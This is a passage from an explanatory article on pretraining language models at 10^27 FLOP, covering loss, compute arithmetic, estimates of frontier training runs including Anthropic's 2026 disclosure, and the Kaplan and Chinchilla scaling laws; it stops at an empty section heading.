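# Pretraining at 10^27 FLOP: step changes in capability or new, harder problems

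## Pretraining, compute and loss

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each thing that might come next. Developers make one by starting with random numbers and adjusting them over trillions of examples until the predictions are good. They call this first stage of training pretraining, and they usually measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The largest documented training runs have taken several times 10^26 FLOP. Developers plan runs above 10^27 (a one followed by 27 zeros), and some may already have begun.

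### Tokens, parameters and the two stages of training

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one splits into several. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained a family of language models, reports that the models use a list of 128,000 tokens and that English text averages 3.94 characters per token. At that rate, a novel of 500,000 characters is about 127,000 tokens.

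Each token becomes a row of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Every layer multiplies the row by stored numbers, called parameters, and mixes in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention. The last layer turns the result into a probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers. In each step of pretraining, the program predicts every next token in a batch of text, calculates which small change to each parameter would have made the correct tokens more probable, and makes all those changes at once. Meta's batches held about 16 million tokens, and the whole run covered 15.6 trillion.

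Llama 3 is a "dense" model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer has many parallel versions, called experts, each with its own parameters, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. A mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters that uses 1 trillion of them per token takes roughly as much compute per token to train as a dense model with 1 trillion parameters. Meta stayed with the dense design for Llama 3 because it wanted a stable training run.

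Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may well reply with five more, since lists of questions are common on the web. Everything developers do to the model afterwards is called post-training. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in several rounds using human feedback. In each round, it first trained the model on sample instructions with good replies, then adjusted it to favour replies that people had preferred over ones they had rejected. Since then, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as writing a program that must pass tests, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

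Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training helps the model access it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay from November 2026. He describes pretraining as creating the system and the later stages as "eliciting" abilities that are already latent in the base model. He grants that this is a simplification and that newer methods blur the line between the stages. But if it is even roughly right, the size of the pretraining run limits what any amount of later work can bring out.

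### Loss

Developers follow the progress of pretraining through one number, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. They take a text that the model has not seen, look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Here T is the number of tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the correct ones. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that the model sees "I" and has to predict the other three words, each of them one token, and that it gives the correct words these (invented) probabilities:

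| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The logarithms add up to 5.99, and dividing by three gives a loss of 2.00 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.05, the loss would have been 1.77. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and about 11.8 if it spread its probability evenly over Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

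This quantity is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 7.4, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

Large models differ little in loss per token, but small differences compound over a passage. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own program code, and OpenAI's recent models below 0.8. The geometric mean probability of the correct token therefore rose from 37% to more than 45%. A fall in loss of 0.01 makes a 1,000-token passage e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable under the model.

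The loss can't reach zero on real text, because the next word depends partly on the writer's choice. Researchers call the part that no model could remove the irreducible loss, and OpenAI does not know how large it is for its own test data. The loss also doesn't measure what post-training adds. Models became far more capable when they learned to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, but Pachocki notes that this did not change the loss.

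Comparing developers is harder still because different token lists and different data give different scores, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The token list alone can have a large effect. Meta's previous list averaged 3.17 characters per token on the English sample, and its new one averages 3.94. A model that predicted the sample equally well per character under both lists would have a 24% higher loss per token under the new one, 0.99 instead of 0.80. With no change in ability, its loss would rise by as much as the gap between GPT-3.5 and the upper edge of OpenAI's recent models.

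### Counting the operations

A simple rule gives the compute of a pretraining run:

C = 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the total training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, explains the factor of six. To make a prediction, the program multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass needs two calculations in every layer, one for the parameters and one for the signal passed to the layer below. Each takes about as much compute as the layer's part of the prediction, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter per token, for a total of 6.

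For Llama 3, six times 405 billion parameters times 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total Meta reports. For a mixture-of-experts model, N must be the number of parameters each token uses.

The 6ND rule works well for ordinary pretraining but poorly for training on very long documents, because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones during attention. *CWM* (2025), a report on an openly available model for writing code, derives this extra compute as 6SdL per token, where S is the length of the passage in tokens, d is the length of the row of numbers representing each token, and L is the number of layers. For the largest Llama 3 model, with d at 16,384 and passages of about 8,000 tokens, the omitted compute is around 4% of the total. At the 128,000-token passages that Meta used in a later, shorter phase, it would be two-thirds as large as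 the 6ND term.

Applying the formula to 10^27 FLOP requires one more assumption, because the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the formula becomes C = 120N², and 10^27 FLOP is enough to train a dense model of about 2.9 trillion parameters on 58 trillion tokens. The largest Llama 3 model has one-seventh as many parameters and was trained on just over a quarter as much data. Meta used about 39 tokens per parameter for it, and at that ratio the same compute would train a model of about 2.1 trillion parameters on 81 trillion tokens. At Meta's characters per token, 58 trillion tokens would fill about 450 million of the novels above.

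### How long 10^27 FLOP takes

NVIDIA lists the H100, the chip that Meta used for Llama 3, at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. That speed requires skipping half of the numbers because they are zero, which ordinary pretraining can't do. The usable peak is half as high, about 10^15 FLOP per second.

No large run gets near peak speed, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Meta reports 38 to 43% of peak for Llama 3, on up to 16,000 chips, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its model database, gives 30 to 50% as typical of large runs. At 40%, a cluster of 100,000 H100s delivers 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so 10^27 FLOP would take about 290 days of continuous running. Such a cluster would draw nearly 140 megawatts by Epoch AI's method for estimating power, which adds the rest of the server and the cooling to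 the 700 watts for each chip.

Chips and training methods improve every year, so a developer planning a very long training run does better to start later with better ones. Epoch AI estimates that this applies to runs longer than about nine months, with a range of 6 to 14 months. It also finds that the training time of leading models had been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020.

Newer chips take the pressure off. A cabinet of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, a later NVIDIA generation, has a listed speed of 360 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to NVIDIA. Halving that for the same reason as before leaves 2.5 × 10^15 per chip, two and a half times the H100. Both kinds of chip also run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. For 100,000 chips at 40% of peak, the durations for 10^27 FLOP are then:

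| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 290 days | 145 days |
| Blackwell Ultra | 116 days | 58 days |

The 8-bit column is somewhat optimistic, since some training steps still need higher precision and faster arithmetic leaves the chips idle for longer while they wait for memory. Even so, a 10^27 FLOP training run was once barely practical and now takes a few months on the same number of chips.

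### Why two FLOP totals may not match

The table also shows a weakness of FLOP as a unit. A 16-bit number has two or three significant decimal digits and an 8-bit number has about one, yet an operation on either counts as one FLOP. Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for this difference. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore use the same hardware and report the same 10^27 FLOP in half the machine time, or twice the FLOP in the same time.

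Many developers publish neither N nor D, so outsiders often have to estimate compute from the hardware, which makes the problem worse. They multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that peak the chips probably reached. The peak speed depends on the number format, so 100,000 H100s running for 290 days could total either 10^27 or 2 × 10^27 FLOP. When the format is unknown, Epoch AI assumes the most likely one. Even its "confident" estimates have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction, which is about half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale.

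A reported compute total may also include more than pretraining. A developer might use 6 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, then truthfully announce a model that took 10^27. Its base model would be a good deal smaller than one pretrained with 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI records later fine-tuning separately where it can tell the phases apart, but figures from companies and journalists often come without a breakdown. Reinforcement learning compute is also hard to count, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, and an estimate based on 6ND leaves out the compute used to generate them.

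For these reasons, the safest reading of "10^27 FLOP" is as a round number for pretraining alone. The step up from 10^26 is still large. At 20 tokens per parameter, ten times the compute means going from 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens to 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens, a little over three times as many of each.

Compute affects the loss first, and researchers have studied that link more closely than any other. It is far less clear how a lower loss turns into abilities. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities OpenAI's models would show at which loss. He does not know what the next stage will bring, and he expects the usual methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well there. The questions about a tenfold increase in compute are therefore what the larger model will be able to do that its predecessor could not, and whether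 its faults will be fewer or only harder to find.

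## How close training runs have come to 10^27 FLOP

No developer has documented a training run above 10^27 FLOP. The largest known run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and still listed it as the record in the summer of 2026. The table below starts with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the last column gives Epoch AI's label.

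| Model | Released | FLOP | Source and basis | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | OpenAI's published parameters and tokens | Close to exact |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from chips and running time | Low |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, apparently from benchmark scores | Low |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, from chips, running time and xAI's statements | High |
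| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | Approximate; no split between pretraining and reinforcement learning |

GPT-3's total is calculated from the developer's own numbers (6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens). The other totals are outsiders' estimates. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

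Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. At that rate, the largest training run should have passed 10^27 FLOP about five months after Grok 4, around the end of 2025. A year later, there is still no public record of a run larger than Grok 4's, so either growth has slowed or developers have stopped disclosing their largest runs.

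Grok 4's total also overstates its pretraining, and nobody outside xAI knows by how much. At the launch, xAI said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, but it gave no FLOP figures. Taken literally, that splits the total equally, with about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for each. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 had already taken 4.6 × 10^26. If Grok 4 started from a base model trained with that much compute, then either reinforcement learning took less than a tenth of the total, or the total is too low and the true figure is nearer 9 × 10^26. The estimates are too rough to show which is right. On these numbers, a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would be between two and four times as large as Grok 4's.

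### How outsiders estimate a run

The most direct method multiplies chips by time. Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of training compute on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from rumours that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 20,000 to 25,000 A100s, the NVIDIA chip that preceded the H100. Each performs about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. He assumes that a run lasts three months and reaches 40% of peak speed:

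22,500 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is the same. That is weak confirmation, since both estimates probably lean on the same rumours.

For models whose parameter count and number of training tokens are public, 6ND approximates the training compute. For the rest, an outsider can try to infer the parameter count from the price charged for using the model. The cost of running a model depends heavily on how many parameters it uses for each token, so an outsider who guesses the developer's profit margin can estimate that number from the price. Guessing the number of training tokens per parameter then gives an estimate of the training compute.

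Epoch AI has a third method for models with no such clues. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested the method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the method estimated 4.6 × 10^24. The method assumes that the new model turns compute into scores about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve, so a developer with better training methods will seem to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, and it gives no figure for either.

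Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ widely by method. Nesov thinks OpenAI probably trained it at the scale of 100,000 H100s running for three months in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is nine times the figure in the table. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same machine time would give 3 × 10^26 FLOP, almost five times the table's figure.

Sometimes the training cost is the only evidence of how much compute a model used. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI could only narrow the compute to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

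### Why pretraining compute grew slowly after GPT-4

Fivefold growth a year from GPT-4 gives 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP by February 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. Between the two models, the record fell below this trend, and a single company, xAI, brought it back. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra reached about 5 × 10^25 at the end of 2023, and no released model on Epoch AI's list exceeded it for more than a year. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3 at 3.8 × 10^25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10^25, less than twice GPT-4's compute.

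One reason was chip supply. Under Nesov's assumptions, a run with ten times GPT-4's training compute needs about 67,000 H100s for three months in 16-bit arithmetic. Until 2024, probably no training cluster had more than about 30,000.

Memory was a second obstacle, because a model too large for a server's memory is slow and expensive to run. Nesov estimates that a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 called for a mixture-of-experts model with about 4.2 trillion total parameters. The H100 servers of the time could comfortably hold about 1.3 trillion, even at four bits per parameter. For the racks of 72 Blackwell chips that followed, he puts the limit at more than 20 trillion.

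Developers had also found cheaper ways to improve their models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic released in December 2026, gives scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4o scores 127, and o3, a reasoning model with almost the same pretraining loss, scores 149. GPT-4.5 scores only 137, despite a clearly lower loss than either. Reinforcement learning had improved o3 more than extra pretraining had improved GPT-4.5. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in other ways too, but a developer looking at these results had little reason to put its next hundred thousand chips into pretraining.

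OpenAI's losses fit this account. Mowshowitz points out that they barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and started to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes the steeper fall in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. It is unclear how much of the fall came from larger runs, because a better recipe can also lower the loss at the same size, and Anthropic's figures suggest that the recipe can matter a great deal.

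### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan published the company's pretraining losses in reply to OpenAI's, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 FLOP, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Many used considerably less. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, confirmed on Twitter that the totals include post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread.

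The disclosure conflicts with what outsiders had assumed. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and Anthropic's releases were obvious candidates. Epoch AI had speculatively put Claude Opus 4, from 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The disclosure doesn't cover that model, but it makes the estimate look high.

The word "most" allows exceptions, and they may be the models that matter here. Anthropic's strongest releases of 2026 belong to the Mythos and Fable line, in which Fable is the generally available version with stronger safeguards. Nesov notes in the same thread that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable exceeding 10^26 FLOP, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably exceeded it too. The smaller Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models could make up the majority without them. The remark about performance records could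 refer to an Opus model that led the field when it came out.

The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心 describes three internal ones, from August, September and November 2026, and Anthropic has given no compute figure for any of them. A model's total can also be small even if its training relied on a larger run. Nesov suspects that Anthropic partly trained Opus 4.8 on the outputs of Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8 benefited from the FLOP used to train Mythos 5, but its total doesn't include them.

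Estimates of Mythos's training compute were much higher before the disclosure. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes, speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that it had trained Mythos with around 10^27 FLOP. The disclosure doesn't refute his estimate, but it weakens his reasoning because it shows a company with a vast supply of compute using a small part of it on each run.

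Kaplan goes further, according to 机器之心. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier with no single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, but thinks much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Anthropic is using these numbers to argue for a lower threshold in frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP, and since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for 10^25. McCandlish says the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He concedes that Anthropic can't see its rivals' training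 data. But if it is right about its efficiency, its low totals are a poor guide to how much compute OpenAI, Google or xAI have used.

### How Nesov revised his estimates

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. To bring them below 10^26 he had to change several assumptions at once:

| | Before the disclosure | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
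| Chips, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Parameters used per token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per such parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Compute from the chips | 3.1 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| Compute from 6ND | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The last two rows follow from the others, assuming his usual three months at 40% of peak. They agree closely both before and after, so each set of assumptions is internally consistent. Half the chips at half the speed give a quarter of the compute. In the calculation from model size and tokens, a smaller model with half as many tokens per parameter also gives a quarter.

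A smaller model costs less to run, so at Opus's price, Anthropic's profit margin would have come out too high. Nesov therefore also assumed that the chips serving the model do useful work at about 40% of their capacity, instead of his earlier 60 to 70%.

He did not observe any of these quantities directly. He revised all of them in response to a single fact from Anthropic, and other combinations would have fit that fact equally well. His revised figures are best treated as one plausible explanation of how Anthropic got below 10^26 FLOP.

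The same caution applies to Mythos and Fable. Nesov earlier estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model of that class, assuming 200,000 H100s and 8-bit arithmetic, and thought Mythos 5 was probably such a model. That would have put a run above 10^27 FLOP already. Since the disclosure, he has used 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic for Fable 5.0, but only as a hypothetical in an argument about monitoring. He now guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training, and that even the strongest unreleased model may owe its low loss to better methods instead of greater size. If he is right, Anthropic has not yet begun its first run above 10^27 FLOP.

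### The runs expected to pass the mark

That run may start in January 2027. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that hold its parameters. Amodei says that no incident prompted it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to post-training anyway, but outsiders cannot verify this.

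Amodei's passage gives no compute figure. Nesov guesses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. He had expected a leading 2027 model to use 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, which is four times as much. The change of number format accounts for a factor of two, and he doesn't explain the remaining factor of two. A cluster equivalent to 200,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, running at 40% of peak, would need about 87 days for 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so pretraining that started in January would end in the spring.

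xAI has announced models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. These sizes make a crossing likely only under certain assumptions, because compute depends on the parameters that a model uses for each token. Suppose that xAI builds mixture-of-experts models that use one parameter in eight, the ratio that Nesov assumes for current large models:

| Total parameters | Used per token | FLOP at 60 tokens per used parameter | FLOP at 120 | Tokens needed for 10^27 FLOP |
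|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | 0.75 trillion | 2.0 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 222 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.25 trillion | 5.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 133 trillion |

Only the larger model exceeds 10^27 FLOP, and only if it is trained on the larger amount of text. That amount, 133 trillion tokens, would be more than eight times what Meta used for Llama 3. If xAI activates a larger share of the parameters, both models could easily exceed 10^27 FLOP. With one in four parameters active and 120 training tokens per active parameter, even the 6-trillion-parameter model would take 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

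## What scaling laws predict for the loss at 10^27 FLOP

A developer can't test a run of 10^27 FLOP before paying for it, so it trains many smaller models, measures how the loss falls as they grow, and extends the curve. A formula fitted to such runs is called a scaling law. The best-known one predicts that the loss at 10^27 FLOP will be only two or three hundredths of a nat lower than at 10^26, a fall of 1 to 2%. That fall is about a third of the loss that a better model could still remove. Much of the argument over whether a tenfold increase in compute is worth the money is about which of these two figures matters.

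### Kaplan's power law

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a graph with logarithmic axes, their losses fell along a nearly straight line as compute rose, which means that the loss follows a power law:

L = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050

L is the loss in nats and C is the compute in FLOP, assuming the developer picks the best model size for each amount of compute. (The paper gives the constant in petaflop-days, each 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. The formula gives a loss of 1.32 nats at 10^26 FLOP and 1.18 at 10^27.

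Those two values are almost certainly too low. The formula has no irreducible term, so its predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to level off eventually, and they found a second reason to distrust the formula at large scale. In their fits, the best use of extra compute was mostly to enlarge the model, while the training data grew only as C^0.26. But they had also measured how the loss depends on data, and with data growing that slowly, the loss could fall only about half as fast as the compute law predicts. The two curves cross at roughly 10^4 petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues expected the law to fail at or before that point, and 10^27 FLOP is more than a thousand times larger.

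Later tests confirm that the formula needs a floor. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compared several formulas by fitting each to results from small training sets and predicting the loss on larger ones. For five language models, a power law without a floor had errors of 0.6 to 1.7%. Adding a constant for the irreducible loss cut the errors to between 0.03 and 0.17%. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a much larger error on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the law without a floor predicted a loss half a nat too low for a model of 12 billion parameters.

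### Hoffmann's correction

The formula that replaced Kaplan's comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who worked at DeepMind and trained more than 400 models. It splits the loss into three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit. Since compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can reduce one of these terms only by increasing the other, and the split with the lowest loss is somewhere between the extremes.

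Hoffmann and colleagues looked for that split in three ways. In one, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, trained models of many sizes at each budget, and found the bottom of the resulting U-shaped curve. Finally they fitted the formula above to all the runs and calculated the best split from it. The results agree closely with one another and disagree with Kaplan's:

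| Estimate | Best model size grows as | Best number of tokens grows as | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 5.4 times the parameters, 1.9 times the tokens |
| Hoffmann: lowest training curve | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 3.2 times each |
| Hoffmann: fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 3.1 and 3.2 times |
| Hoffmann: fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 2.9 and 3.5 times |

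Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it over the course of a run, and a model reaches its best loss only once the rate is low. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run and also relied on losses from partway through, which are higher than the losses of runs planned to end at that point. At small budgets, this most understated the performance of large models, which had seen the fewest tokens. The best model size therefore looked too small at low compute and seemed to grow too fast as compute rose.

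The other cause was model size. Kaplan didn't count the parameters of the embedding, the table that turns tokens into rows of numbers, in N, and most of his models were small enough for this to matter. By the formula in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), the embedding makes up half of a model that has about 10 million other parameters. The paper assumes Hoffmann's law, simulates 20 models in Kaplan's size range, counts their parameters as Kaplan did, and recovers an exponent close to 0.73. So Kaplan's measurements were roughly what Hoffmann's law would produce at that scale, and the mistake was to extend them to models a thousand times larger.

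Hoffmann's result also removes most of the contradiction that worried Kaplan. If tokens grow as C^0.50, Kaplan's data law implies that the data-limited loss falls as C^−0.048, nearly as fast as C^−0.050.

DeepMind tested the new advice against Gopher, its largest model at the time, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Researchers now call the formula the Chinchilla law.

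### The loss at 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP

The paper prints the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these, the best split of 10^26 FLOP is a model of 330 billion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(3.3 × 10^11)^0.34 + 410.7/(5.0 × 10^13)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.049 + 0.060 = 1.80

At 10^27 FLOP, the best split is 0.94 trillion parameters and 178 trillion tokens:

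L = 1.69 + 0.035 + 0.042 = 1.77

The two penalties add up to the reducible loss, which falls 30%, from 0.109 to 0.077. At the best split, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α + β)), where the exponent is −0.154, so each further tenfold increase in compute would also remove 30% of what remains.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found problems with these constants. The team recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a scatter plot in Hoffmann's paper, fitted the formula again and got different constants. Hoffmann's margins of error also looked impossibly narrow. Narrowing the exponent for model size to between 0.454 and 0.455, as Hoffmann did, would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's original fit also implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas Chinchilla used 20, the ratio supported by Hoffmann's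 other two methods.

Hoffmann's team confirmed that the poor fit came from averaging the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the errors look so small that their fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print also inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 10^11 tokens.

The table works out both budgets with each set of constants.

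| | Hoffmann, as printed | Hoffmann, unrounded | Besiroglu's refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Loss at 10^26 FLOP | 1.799 | 1.795 | 1.880 |
| Loss at 10^27 FLOP | 1.767 | 1.764 | 1.859 |
| Fall in loss | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| Fall in the reducible part | 30% | 30% | 34% |
| Best model size at 10^27 | 0.9 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 3.3 trillion |
| Best number of tokens at 10^27 | 178 trillion | 137 trillion | 50 trillion |

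The refit is the better guide, because it fits the data better and agrees with the other two methods. It lowers the predicted gain from 0.032 to 0.021 nats, mainly because its estimate of the loss floor, E, is higher, which leaves less loss to remove. The share of the reducible loss that disappears hardly changes. The level of the loss is much less certain than the size of the fall. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for E, which is more than the predicted gain from ten times the compute. They also excluded five outlier runs that had very little data for their model size, and including those runs raises E to 1.89.

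The best model size differs by more than a factor of three between the fits, and Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the data at 10^26 FLOP and above. With the refitted constants, though, training at either 4 or 40 tokens per parameter would raise the loss at 10^27 FLOP by only about 0.001 nats over the best split.

All these losses apply to DeepMind's text and token list, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's losses on its own code. The percentage fall in the reducible part is more likely to carry over to other data, but it also depends on exponents that each developer has to measure for itself.

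### Why the loss might follow a power law

Researchers found the power law by experiment and have since tried to explain it. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu offers an explanation based on the structure of the models. A model must represent far more features of a text than there are dimensions in each token's vector. It therefore stores features as overlapping directions, and the overlaps cause errors. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the vector's width halves this part of the loss.

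On Liu's account, depth, unlike width, reduces loss mainly because layers average out one another's errors, as repeated measurements do, and this part of the loss is inversely proportional to the number of layers. The number of parameters, N, grows as the width squared times the depth, so doubling both width and depth multiplies N by eight and halves the loss due to each. If the two grow in proportion, their combined loss is therefore proportional to N^(−1/3), close to the measured exponents of 0.34 and 0.35. A similar argument about training predicts an error inversely proportional to the cube root of training time. The measured exponents for data, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of one-third.

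With both exponents at one-third, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), or by 32% for each tenfold increase in compute. That is between Hoffmann's 30% and Besiroglu's 34%. The agreement is encouraging, but the theory came after the measurements, so the known results could have guided it. The theory also can't predict the irreducible loss, which depends on the text. It does give a reason to expect the same slope as long as overlap and averaging remain the main sources of error, and it gives no reason to expect a change at 10^27 FLOP in particular.

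### How far the extrapolation reaches

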